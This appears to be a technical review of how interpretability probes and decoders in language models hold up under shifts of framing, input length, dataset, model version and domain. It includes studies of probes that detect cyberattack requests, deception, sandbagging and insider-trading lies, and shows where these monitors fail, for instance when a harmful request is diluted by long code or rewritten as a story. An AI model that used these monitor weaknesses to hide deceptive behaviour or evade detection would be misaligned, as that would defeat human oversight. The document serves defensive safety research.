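Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, ran roughly the opposite experiment, changing the task while keeping the wording that determines the label. They put one of two framings before each question, such as "Your answer will be scored for correctness" or "A friend is asking you this casually", and fitted probes to tell the two apart. They used six such pairs, covering things like the stakes, the audience and the effort required. The probes were fitted on mathematical problems or general-knowledge questions and tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual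 questions.

The frozen probes averaged 68% accuracy on the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), 94% on the 14B version, 80% on the 30B and 75% on the 235B. On Llama 4 Scout they reached 54%. Li and colleagues take the Qwen results as evidence of internal states that do not depend on the task.

The target prompts reuse the same framing templates, so a text-only classifier could do very well on both tasks by detecting the phrase "scored for correctness", without any information about the model's state. The result therefore shows that these probes often still work when the question changes, but showing more than that would require a new set of framings.

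Even this easier transfer sometimes failed. On the 30B model, the probe for high or low stakes fell from 100% to 50%. With equal numbers of both framings, a probe scores 50% if it puts every prompt on the same side of the cut-off, so an offset between the tasks may explain the drop. Some of the variation is probably noise. Every transfer score for the two largest models is a multiple of 0.25, which suggests that each score comes from very few test prompts.

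### Length

A language model's input can be a single question or several software repositories with a question attached. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team trained most of the probe designs without long inputs, then tested them on long prompts that combined harmful requests with large amounts of code. Similarly constructed harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

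| Classifier | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
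| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

(False alarms here are on ordinary traffic. The attention probes also pass each activation through a small neural network, so they are not linear.)

The linear probe's failure follows from how it combines tokens. It scores every token and takes the mean:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j + b.$$

Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, each token of code scores −1, and the cut-off is 0. The mean score for the request alone is 5. Adding 900 tokens of code lowers the mean to −0.4, and in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1. The probe still gives the harmful tokens a high score, but there are too few of them to keep the mean above the cut-off.

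Averaging the scores is the same as scoring the average activation, so this is a merger of the kind described earlier. If $m$ of a prompt's $n$ tokens are harmful, replacing them with harmless code changes the average activation by only $m/n$ of the distance between the activations of harmful tokens and code. In the example, $m/n$ is 1/9,000. Lowering the cut-off helps only if harmless prompts vary by less than this change.

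Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution but creates a different problem. If $q$ is the chance that a harmless token exceeds the cut-off, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt triggers a false alarm with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If each token independently has a probability $q$ of one in a million of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.1% at 1,000 tokens and 59% at 900,000. Real tokens are not independent, but longer prompts still raise the chance of a false alarm. One design in the study trained an attention probe as usual, then took the highest token score for each of its components. It missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of the harmless long prompts.

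The designs that held up best are a compromise between the two. They average scores over a window of ten tokens, which smooths out isolated high scores, and then take the highest average. An automated search program produced a design that did about as well, missing 4.8% of long attacks with a false alarm rate of 1.7%.

The two linear rows in the table are especially informative. The training procedure is the same for both, and only the way of combining the token scores differs. For the second, the team computed a running average,

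$$a_j = 0.5\,(w \cdot h_j + b) + 0.5\,a_{j-1},$$

and took its highest value. Missed attacks fell from 99.1% to 1.7%. The direction $w$ therefore still detects attacks in long inputs, and most of the failure came from averaging. The price was a false-alarm rate of 13.6% on long traffic, and of 75% on harmless conversations about security.

An attention probe refitted on long inputs had a miss rate of 1.3%, which confirms that the activations contain the information. The team reports that training on long inputs raised training costs 22-fold because the activations do not fit in the accelerators' memory. The linear probe with mean pooling has no such comparison, though the arithmetic suggests that refitting would not help it much.

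Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text, serves as a strong text-only baseline. It also deals with a weakness in the comparison. The long attacks contain different harmful requests from the short ones, so in principle they might just be harder to recognise. But Flash missed slightly fewer of the long attacks than the short ones, which makes this unlikely. (The smaller Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks, so reading the text is no guarantee either.)

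Better pooling did not solve the problems caused by other changes of context. The windowed attention probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. When a language model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The probes' main advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Using the probe for clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

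### Dataset

A new dataset usually changes the vocabulary, format and subject matter together. Tsatsos measured how much worse probes that detect harmful requests perform after such a change. He trained them on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which even the safe ones contain alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not. He then tested the probes, without retraining them, on OR-Bench, whose safe prompts also sound harmful.

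Probes on four base models had AUROCs of 0.88–0.93 on held-out types of XSTest prompt, but only 0.67–0.84 on OR-Bench. A text-only classifier that used sequences of three to five characters fell from 0.73 to 0.64. The probes' advantage over this classifier was therefore 0.15–0.20 on XSTest and 0.03–0.20 on OR-Bench. The smallest advantage, 0.03, was for Llama 3.1 8B, where the error ranges of the probe and the text-only classifier overlap. Testing on XSTest alone would have made that probe look much better than the text-only classifier.

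The cut-offs transferred even less well than the rankings. A cut-off that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores. At its default cut-off of 0, the probe caught 59–81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29–42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. It flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test on ordinary traffic would not have revealed these false positives.

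Refitting the probe on OR-Bench would show how much of the fall in AUROC is due to the old weights. The rest could be due to the activations or to the labels, which come from OR-Bench's moderation process.

Deception probes have failed more severely. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B separated honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. An August 2026 replication fitted similar probes on five Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of Apollo's datasets: role-played lies, lies about insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test).

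Probes had an average AUROC of about 0.9 on held-out examples from the dataset they were fitted on. When they were applied to a different dataset without refitting, the average over 30 tests was 0.468. In all five models, probes fitted on role-play tended to rank sandbagging examples in the wrong order, with AUROCs from 0.16 to 0.27.

The within-dataset scores show, as a refitted probe would, that the classes are separable in each setting, and an offset cannot push an AUROC below 0.5. It is less certain what the probes detect. The role-play replies are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers. Even the model with 1 billion parameters separated honest from sandbagged answers almost perfectly, which suggests a superficial cue. A text-only classifier could have tested for such a cue. Without that test, the reversal may reflect differences between the two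 datasets more than how models represent deception.

These results do not contradict Apollo's. The small models read replies written by the 70B model, and a model that reads another model's lie is not itself lying. The replication also did not repeat the full set of transfers on the 70B model, so the effects of model size and training data cannot be separated. Kirch and colleagues studied how such "off-policy" training data affects probes. They compared eight behaviours and found that deception probes lost the most AUROC after a change of domain.

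### Model version

Developers release new versions of a model too often for researchers to want to collect new labels each time. Tsatsos tested whether the harmful-request probes still work on later versions, using two successors of each base model. One was the developer's own chat version. The other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with its larger model R1. The prompts had no chat formatting, so every version received the same tokens.

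The AUROCs on held-out types of XSTest prompt were:

| Base model | Base | Distilled, frozen | Distilled, refitted | Chat, frozen | Chat, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

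A frozen probe's score fell by at most 0.011 from its score on the base model, and sometimes rose. On OR-Bench, the changes ranged from a drop of 0.015 to a gain of 0.053. Moving the same probes from XSTest to OR-Bench on the base models lowered their scores by 0.09 to 0.24, so changing the dataset reduced scores far more than changing the model.

The comparison with the base model slightly understates the loss from reusing the probe, because the successors' activations separate the classes a little better. The frozen probe scores between 0.006 and 0.033 lower than a refitted one, which is still a small loss.

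The concept direction did move. From base to distilled model it turned by 30° to 35°, and from base to chat model by 17° to 34°. The alignment formula helps to explain why this did so little harm. With isotropic scatter, a turn of angle $\theta$ leaves the old direction with a share $\cos\theta$ of the class separation, so the AUROC becomes

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{frozen}} = \Phi\big(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_{\text{refitted}})\big).$$

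If a refitted probe scores 0.93 and the direction has turned by 35°, the frozen probe should score 0.89. On the distilled Llama model, the frozen probe scored slightly higher, at 0.897. Across the four distilled models, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation, compared with the 82–86% predicted from the angles. Some of the turn may have been into directions that do not affect the probe's output. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory, and the effect was not consistent in the chat models.

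He also checked whether distillation had turned the harm direction more than others. He built 38 other directions from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median, and most turned by similar amounts. So the turn seems to be part of a general change in the activations. The angle of the turn did not predict how much AUROC a probe gained or lost.

These results cover four base models from two families and one distillation recipe. They also concern whether a request looks harmful, which both successors have to recognise much as the base model did. The weaker transfer of truth probes to sycophantic lies in chat models suggests that properties that later training targets directly may be less stable. Sharing a base model also makes transfer more likely. Tsatsos cites earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained models to misbehave after a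 trigger and found that directions for detecting this transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

Even here, the cut-off transferred less well than the ranking. On the distilled models, the frozen probes flagged 38–68% of OR-Bench's benign but alarming prompts, up from 29–42% on the base models, while their AUROC on the same benchmark stayed about the same or improved. This suggests that distillation raised the scores of both classes, as an offset along $w$ would. If so, a new cut-off would reduce the false alarms again without changing the probe's weights.

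## Adding a difference vector before decoding

If a change of context only shifts the activations, shifting them back should make the old decoder work again. In a July 2026 conference paper, Dai and colleagues tested this with a decoder that tracks which things in a short story belong together. They added the mean difference between two contexts to each activation before decoding it, and the decoder's R² on new subject matter rose. They write in the abstract that such vectors enable transfer across contexts, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the difference vector in their formula depends on the labels that the decoder is supposed to recover.

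### Numbering a story

One of the stories describes three products in a market. It tells the reader where each product comes from, who designed it, where it goes for export and which country bans it:

| | 1. Manufactured in | 2. Designed in | 3. Exported to | 4. Banned in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boot | Mexico | Jordan | Turkey | India |
| 2. Radio | Japan | Brazil | France | Canada |
| 3. Chair | Sweden | Argentina | Australia | Spain |

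The products are the entities, and the countries are their attributes. Entities and relations are numbered in the order the story introduces them, so the label for "France" is (2, 3). The decoder has to recover both numbers from the activation of the token "France".

Dai and colleagues built 1,000 stories in each of five domains: products and countries, people and cities, people and jobs, people and objects, and people and their relations (spouse, child, teacher and boss). They filled in templates at random and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as short narratives. Each story has three entities and four relations, which makes twelve attributes.

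They fitted a separate PLS decoder for each domain on 4,096-dimensional activations from Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. The numbers were easiest to decode in the middle layers, so the main experiments use layer 15. Two to five components gave a near-perfect fit. In plots of the two leading components, the tokens form a rough grid, with entity numbers increasing in one direction and relation numbers in another.

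The models also seem to use this grid to answer questions. In one test, the prompt gives an example from the story and asks for the matching attribute of another entity ("given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?"). Moving the example's activation from one relation number to the next made the original answer less likely and the next relation's answer more likely. Disturbing the attributes' activations within the decoder's subspace lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

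### One subspace or several

Dai and colleagues consider two hypotheses about what happens between domains. Let $h_S^{(i,j)}$ be a source-domain activation for entity number $i$ and relation number $j$, and $h_T^{(i,j)}$ a target-domain activation with the same numbers. If the subspace is global, a single projection matrix $W$ works everywhere:

$$W h_S^{(i,j)} \approx W h_T^{(i,j)}.$$

Alternatively, each domain has its own subspace, and a translation connects them. The source's matrix $W_S$ then works on the target after the addition of a difference vector:

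$$W_S\, h_S^{(i,j)} \approx W_S \big(h_T^{(i,j)} + \Delta^{(i,j)}\big), \qquad \Delta^{(i,j)} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_S^{(i,j)} - h_T^{(i,j)}\big].$$

Without the correction, Dai and colleagues typically found an R² of 0.45 to 0.8 between domains for the Llama model, in a shorter March 2026 paper that had not been peer reviewed. R² cannot exceed the squared correlation between predictions and targets, so the correlations were at least about 0.67 to 0.89. The old weights therefore still put the tokens in roughly the right order in most cases, which is a much milder failure than the reversals in conversations.

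The number of components may have contributed to the loss. Dai and colleagues used 15 components for the uncorrected transfer test, although two to five were enough within a domain. The extra components could have fitted features of the source domain that don't carry over. Testing transfer with different numbers of components would show whether a simpler decoder needs less correction.

Adding the difference vectors raised R² in both models. Dai and colleagues conclude from this that the position of the subspace varies between domains while the relationship between the subspaces is consistent. They report the corrected scores only in heatmaps, with no average or range in the text.

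### The superposition explanation

To explain the improvement, Dai and colleagues turn to superposition, the idea that a network stores many features in the same entries by letting their directions overlap. They write each activation as the sum of an index part, which carries the two numbers, and a context part:

$$h_S = f_{\text{index}} v_{\text{index}} + f_S v_c, \qquad h_T = f_{\text{index}} v_{\text{index}} + f_T v_c.$$

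Here the $v$ are the feature directions and the $f$ are the feature strengths. Because the directions overlap, $W_S v_c$ is not zero, and the context part contributes to the decoder's output. In the source domain this contribution is always $f_S W_S v_c$, so fitting the decoder can correct for it. In the target domain it is $f_T W_S v_c$, so the predictions are wrong. Adding $(f_S - f_T) v_c$ before decoding returns the contribution to $f_S W_S v_c$, the value in the data used to fit the decoder.

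The argument assumes that the index part is identical in the two equations. If it is, subtracting one equation from the other leaves $(f_S - f_T) v_c$ for every entity and relation, so all twelve difference vectors between two domains are the same. The change of domain would then be a constant offset, which adding a single vector would correct. If the index part differs between domains, the difference vectors also differ, and the derivation no longer explains why adding them helps.

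### Why the correction needs the answer

The formula for $\Delta^{(i,j)}$ has a separate vector for each pair of numbers. Write $\mu_S^{(i,j)}$ and $\mu_T^{(i,j)}$ for the mean activations of a pair in the two domains, so that $\Delta^{(i,j)} = \mu_S^{(i,j)} - \mu_T^{(i,j)}$. Adding this to a target activation gives

$$h_T^{(i,j)} + \Delta^{(i,j)} = \mu_S^{(i,j)} + \big(h_T^{(i,j)} - \mu_T^{(i,j)}\big).$$

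The term in brackets averages to zero over the target tokens with that pair, so the correction always moves each pair's target mean onto its source mean. Because twelve difference vectors can connect any two sets of twelve means, the translation hypothesis is true by construction for the means. It would hold for them even if the target activations contained no information about the numbers.

The next table shows this for the relation number alone. The decoder is perfect in the source domain, and the activations have no scatter. "One average vector" means the average of the twelve difference vectors, added to every token.

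| Target domain | Output for relations 1, 2, 3, 4 | R², uncorrected | R², one average vector | R², one vector per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Compressed | 1.75, 2.25, 2.75, 3.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| No information | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed | 4, 3, 2, 1 | −3 | −3 | 1 |

With one vector per pair, the score is perfect in every row. The average vector repairs only the offset, as the constant-offset rule requires.

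Scatter in the decoder's outputs lowers these scores without making the test more informative. Suppose the outputs in the no-information row vary around 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The true relation numbers have a variance of 1.25, so adding one vector per pair gives an R² of $1 - 0.0625/1.25 = 0.95$, while adding the average vector gives −0.05. A corrected R² of 0.95 could therefore come from a target domain that contains no information for the decoder to read.

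Applying the pair-specific correction also requires the labels. To decode "France" in the story about the radio, one has to add $\Delta^{(2,3)}$, which requires already knowing that France has entity number 2 and relation number 3. The method therefore can't be applied directly to a new story without labels. One could instead add the vector for the pair that the uncorrected decoder predicts, but if that prediction is wrong, the correction tends to shift the output towards the same wrong pair.

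Decoders fitted in this experiment's target domains work almost perfectly, so those domains contain the numbers and the no-information row does not describe the real data. But the corrected R² would have been high in all four cases, so its rise is not evidence that the domains differ by a translation.

### Which vector did the experiments use?

The paper is unclear about whether the experiments followed the printed formula. The equations in the main text have a vector for each pair, but the accompanying description mentions a single translation vector for two contexts, and the notation in the superposition derivation omits the pair. Dai and colleagues also don't say whether they calculated the vectors on different stories from the ones they scored.

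The lack of a held-out split matters less than the use of labels. If a vector for one pair is the difference between two averages of about 1,000 tokens each, the sampling error in each average is about 3% of the tokens' standard deviation ($1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$). Recalculating the vectors on held-out stories would barely change the scores. The method would also still need labels, because choosing the vector for each held-out token requires looking up its pair.

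One ablation suggests which version Dai and colleagues used. They applied the decoder to the difference vector alone, without the target activation. An average vector would be the same for every token, so the decoder would always make the same prediction and its R² could not exceed 0. Yet they report that the difference vector alone sometimes did better than the uncorrected target activations, although it did worse in other cases, such as from objects to cities and from jobs to cities. Since uncorrected scores on Llama were typically well above 0, the vectors in this ablation probably varied from pair to pair.

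This result is also evidence against the superposition explanation, in which the difference vector contains no index information. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may contain some index information, and suggest that it mixes context and index features because their directions overlap.

A little algebra shows what a good score for the vector alone would mean. Suppose that in the target domain the frozen decoder's output rises by only $k$ when the true number rises by 1. In the source domain it rises by 1, so the difference vector supplies the missing $1 - k$. Leaving offsets and scatter aside, R² is

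$$1 - (1-k)^2 \ \text{ for the target activation}, \qquad 1 - k^2 \ \text{ for the difference vector}.$$

With $k = 0.3$, the scores are 0.51 and 0.91. The vector alone does better whenever $k$ is below one half, meaning the frozen decoder captures less than half of the differences between the numbers. In that case the domains differ by more than an offset, so no constant vector would be enough.

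### The other ablations

Dai and colleagues compared the difference vector with four more alternatives: a random vector, a vector with the same length but a random direction, a vector with the same direction but a random length, and a matrix learned to map target activations onto source activations. All four did worse than the difference vector in both models. There is reason to expect each of them to do worse whether or not the domains differ by a translation.

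The two versions with random directions are easy to beat because adding a random vector should barely change most predictions. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given row of $W_S$, with a typical cosine of about 1/64.

Scaling the difference vector without changing its direction is a slightly better control, but its result is also predictable. Scaling by a factor $t$ moves the mean of a pair to $\mu_T + t(\mu_S - \mu_T)$, which equals the source mean only when $t = 1$ and otherwise falls short of it or overshoots.

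The most interesting alternative to the difference vector is a learned matrix $M$, which the researchers fitted by minimising the squared distance between $h_S$ and $M h_T$. Fitting $M$ may well require labels to pair source activations with target activations, but applying it requires none, because $M$ acts on the target activation alone. If each pair had its own difference vector, the comparison was uneven, because the vector already encoded the correct answer while the matrix had to work from the target activation. $M$ could also easily have fitted noise, since each of its 4,096 outputs has 4,096 weights and a domain has only 12,000 attribute tokens, or about three for each of an output's weights.

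The missing baseline is the average difference vector, which depends only on the two domains. Every story contains each pair once, so the average label is (2, 2.5) in all five domains. On its own training data, a PLS decoder's average prediction equals the average label. Adding the average difference vector would therefore bring the average target prediction to (2, 2.5) and remove the average error, which is the most any constant vector can do. This vector can be computed without target labels from the mean over all tokens in each domain, so adding it amounts to re-centring the activations. If this baseline matched the pair-specific vectors, that would support the translation hypothesis. Any gap between the two would measure how much of the loss comes from rotated or compressed directions.

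Another test would be to deliberately add the wrong pair's vector, such as adding $\Delta^{(1,1)}$ to the activation of a token labeled (2, 3). If the domains differ only by an offset, all the vectors are equal and the decoder still returns (2, 3). If the target activations contain no index information that the decoder can use, it returns (1, 1), because its output depends only on the vector. Intermediate results would show how much the vector and the token's own activation each contribute.

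### Where the decoder needed no correction

Within a domain, the frozen decoders still worked when the stories were changed. Dai and colleagues left the first entity's sentence alone and either removed some attributes of the other two or mentioned them in a different order, keeping the original numbers as labels. Decoders transferred between original, shortened and reordered stories with an R² of around 0.8 in every domain and both models. Transfer also stayed largely stable in another variant, where the story switches between entities before it has finished with any of them. This last test makes it less likely that the entity number just measures how far into the text a token comes.

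The result for the relation number is more doubtful. In the stories the paper prints, each domain introduces its relations in a fixed order, so relation 4 in the country domain always concerns a ban. Reordering the later sentences does not change this, because each relation keeps its label. A decoder that detected the meaning of "banned" would pass these tests without representing any order.

There is direct evidence that meaning has an effect. Dai and colleagues wrote extra stories in which some relations mean nearly the same thing, such as hating a job and disliking one. After projection, attributes with similar relations had similar positions, which they interpret as semantic information within the same subspace. Moving to another domain is a better test of whether the decoder tracks order, because the relations there have other meanings, and R² fell there. The test is still imperfect,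 since the fourth relation is "disliked" in both the city and the job domains.

The researchers also varied which entities have which relations, constructing 13 patterns in the city and country domains with 1,000 stories for each. Decoders had an R² of around 0.95 on the pattern they were fitted to and generally transferred well to the others, with exceptions involving the three simplest patterns. Pattern 1, for example, contains only the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (3, 4), so the relation number determines the entity number, and their correlation is 0.94. In pattern 13, which has nine attributes, the correlation is exactly 0.

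A decoder fitted on pattern 1 can predict the entity number from relation information, which stops working in pattern 13. This problem comes from the training labels, as with the truth probes trained only on affirmative statements, so adding an average difference vector would not solve it. Transfer in the opposite direction, from pattern 13 to patterns 1–3, also suffered, but it recovered when the researchers scored only the relation number. They explain that the entity number is redundant in the simple stories. Redundant labels alone should not cause errors in a decoder that has learned to separate the two numbers, so the models may represent the entity number differently when the relation already identifies the attribute.

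A frozen decoder also handled new vocabulary on a much simpler task. In each example, two people with different jobs live in different countries, and a later sentence gives the gender of the person in each country. The decoder reads the token "female" and must identify whether it describes, say, the nurse or the chief executive. Dai and colleagues trained the decoder on the same template with different words and tested it on 400 examples with the model Tulu 2 13B. It was right in 95% of cases that fit gender stereotypes and 94% of those that contradict them. Asking the model directly gave roughly 100% and 56%, and an earlier method by Feng and colleagues for finding such a subspace gave 93% and 83% (Dai and colleagues estimated both pairs of comparison figures from bar charts).

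Natural text was harder. Dai and colleagues trained a decoder on one set of annotated documents from Re-DocRED and tested it on another. They compared the 50 test examples most similar to the training data with 50 of middling similarity and the 50 least similar. R² was higher for the more similar examples. They infer that a decoder can work without correction when the contexts are close enough, which fits the good transfer within each story domain.

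### A binding probe under new conditions

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) also applied a frozen binding probe to new conditions, but without correcting the activations. Their prompts list eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a query about one noun. The pairings are new in every prompt, so a model cannot answer from what it learned in training. The probe reads the last token of the query and picks one of 25 action words. In the story experiments, the probe predicts entity and relation numbers from a different token, so the two setups are only loosely comparable.

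On prompts the model answered wrongly, the probe's accuracy was on average 20 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight words in the prompt. When the researchers kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the query, the probe's choice followed the new noun, with an average accuracy 37 points above the same baseline. The probe was therefore not just detecting which words were present or which came last.

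For the transfer test, Ravulapalli and colleagues used the probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The score is the probe's confidence, with a plus sign if the probe agrees with the model and a minus sign if it disagrees. They compared its AUROC with that of the model's own confidence in its answer. The table gives the probe's advantage, averaged over six models and for the weakest one, OLMoE:

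| Test condition | Average advantage | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.120 | 0.018 |
| New nouns and action words | 0.110 | 0.039 |
| New filler text | 0.104 | 0.032 |
| New amount of interference | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| New words and filler text | 0.074 | −0.081 |
| New interference and filler text | 0.073 | −0.149 |

When one condition changed, every model kept an advantage, which averaged 0.100. When two conditions changed together, all six models except OLMoE kept it. These changes are smaller than the move from a story about products to one about families, because the list format stays the same.

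The measure is also indirect. The probe's advantage over the model's confidence can stay at 0.1 while both AUROCs fall, so the table does not show how well the probe decodes the pairings after a shift. The result for new words is especially hard to interpret because the probe has one output for each action word in training, and the paper does not explain how it could predict a word outside that set. If it cannot, its prediction would differ from every answer, and the score would reflect only the probe's confidence.

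The same study shows how much a correct label can help in choosing a difference vector. To repair wrong answers, Ravulapalli and colleagues took the vector from the mean activation for the word the model had chosen to the mean for the word the probe had found, and added it to the activation at the probe's layer. If the probe agreed with the model, they added nothing. The vector is again a difference between class means, but here it changes the model's answer instead of preparing the activation for a decoder. This raised accuracy on all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average.

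A second version of the intervention used the correct word in place of the probe's choice and served as an upper bound. It corrected about 80% of wrong answers on average and never made a right answer wrong. The version that relied on the probe corrected 44% of wrong answers and preserved between 64% and 97% of the right ones, depending on the model. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, using the correct word corrected 94% of wrong answers, while using the probe's choice corrected 31%.

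## Other corrections: re-centring, shared subspaces and mixed training data

Several other corrections can be applied without knowing each activation's label, unlike Dai and colleagues' pair-specific vectors. Training on many source datasets needs nothing from the target context, re-centring needs only unlabelled activations, and a search for transferable directions needs some labelled examples. These corrections also repair different failures, and only some can help when the concept direction changes between contexts.

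### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained truth probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds: short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion. Each example is a prompt with a correct or incorrect response. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the probes take as input the last token's output from selected attention heads, the components through which a layer draws on earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues selected the heads by fitting a trial probe to each of the model's 1,024 heads and keeping the most accurate one or two for each training dataset.

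The table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets, where guessing would give 50%:

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset (TruthfulQA) | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets, none from the test tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| All datasets, including the test datasets' own training examples | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The mixture also did better than asking the model whether the response was correct, which gave 64.8%. With Mistral 7B, the difference of means reached 77.1%.

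More than half of the remaining gap for logistic regression comes from the two summarisation datasets. On one of them, accuracy rose from 64% to 90% when the training data included examples from that dataset, while on TriviaQA it rose only from 71% to 75%. Adding examples from the target dataset did little for the difference-of-means probe, probably because one dataset among dozens barely changes the pooled average.

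A simple model shows why a mixture can find a direction that a single context misses. Let the concept direction in context $i$ be $u_i = g + s_i$, where $g$ is common to all contexts and $s_i$ is specific to one. With balanced classes and equal numbers of examples from $k$ contexts, the pooled difference of means is

$$g + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i.$$

If the specific parts are equally long and orthogonal to each other and to $g$, their average is only $1/\sqrt{k}$ as long as one of them. The next table applies the alignment formula to a new context, assuming that the specific parts are twice as long as $g$ and that the new context's class means are $4\sigma$ apart:

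| Source contexts | Cosine with the new concept direction | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.38 | 22% |
| 41 | 0.43 | 20% |
| Unlimited | 0.45 | 19% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten contexts. The error rate never approaches the 2.3% of a refitted probe, because the refitted probe can also use the part specific to the new context. More examples from the same contexts would not shorten the average of the $s_i$. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

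Averaging cannot remove a cue that all the training datasets share. For many of the datasets, GPT models wrote the incorrect answers, while the correct ones came from the original data. A probe that detected machine-written text would transfer well among those datasets without detecting truth. Some of the TruthfulQA probe's failure may also come from an offset in its scores, since Liu and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off.

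Training on a mixture of contexts also doesn't guarantee that a probe will work in contexts unlike those in the mixture. If a new context has $s = -2g$, its concept direction is $-g$ and the probe's ranking reverses, however many ordinary contexts it was trained on. Gemma's probe still reversed in later conversations although its training data included opposite day, and Ying and colleagues' joint probes failed on sycophancy when the training data excluded it.

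More recent results from mixed training data are less encouraging than the 2024 result. Azizian and colleagues and Stacey and colleagues both trained probes on mixtures of datasets, and both sets of probes transferred poorly. Their mixtures contained far fewer than 41 datasets, but the simple model suggests that adding more would bring diminishing returns.

### Choosing components by their descriptions

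Another approach keeps a single source dataset but limits which directions the probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) They trained the probe on Apollo's role-played lies and tested it on three other datasets. In the first, the model acts as a trader and either admits or hides its use of insider information. In the second, someone asks the model to confirm that it used none. The third tests for sandbagging.

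The activations came from layer 15 and were averaged over the response. Yoo and Skapars rescaled all of them using the source data's means and variances. They then found the source's principal components, the orthogonal directions along which its activations vary most, and kept the first 100. A logistic probe trained on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on the insider-trading reports, 0.874 on the confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging.

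To choose components without any target data, Yoo and Skapars used GPT-5 mini as a judge. For each component, the judge received the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast between them and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere, with instructions to give low scores to surface cues such as particular words. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. One of the 19 separates denying or deflecting from giving details, and another concerns hedged, defensive wording like that of a press statement.

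They then trained a new probe on the source data using only these 19 components. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the reports and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. On the confirmations, where the original probe already did well, the choice of components made little difference. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse than the judge's selection on the reports and sandbagging. The 81 components the judge had not selected did worse on all three datasets.

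This method can help with a turn, because removing a component changes the probe's direction. How much the judge's descriptions contributed is less clear. The judge gave the maximum score to only one of the five components with the largest weights in a source probe, so its selection dropped most of the directions that probe relied on. A random selection of 19 components would usually drop most of them too, and comparing the two selections would show whether the descriptions matter. The evidence also comes from one model and one source dataset, which has only 231 examples after ambiguous replies are removed.

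### Re-centring as a difference vector

Re-centring subtracts each context's own mean activation before decoding. Let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ be the means of all activations in the source and the target, whatever their labels. A probe fitted on centred source activations computes $w \cdot (h - \mu_S) + b$. Applied to centred target activations, it computes

$$w \cdot (h - \mu_T) + b = w \cdot \big(h + (\mu_S - \mu_T) - \mu_S\big) + b.$$

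The right-hand side is the original probe applied to $h + (\mu_S - \mu_T)$, so re-centring is the same as adding the difference between the two contexts' overall means. Calculating this difference requires no labels, but it does require knowing which context each activation comes from and having enough activations from that context to estimate a mean.

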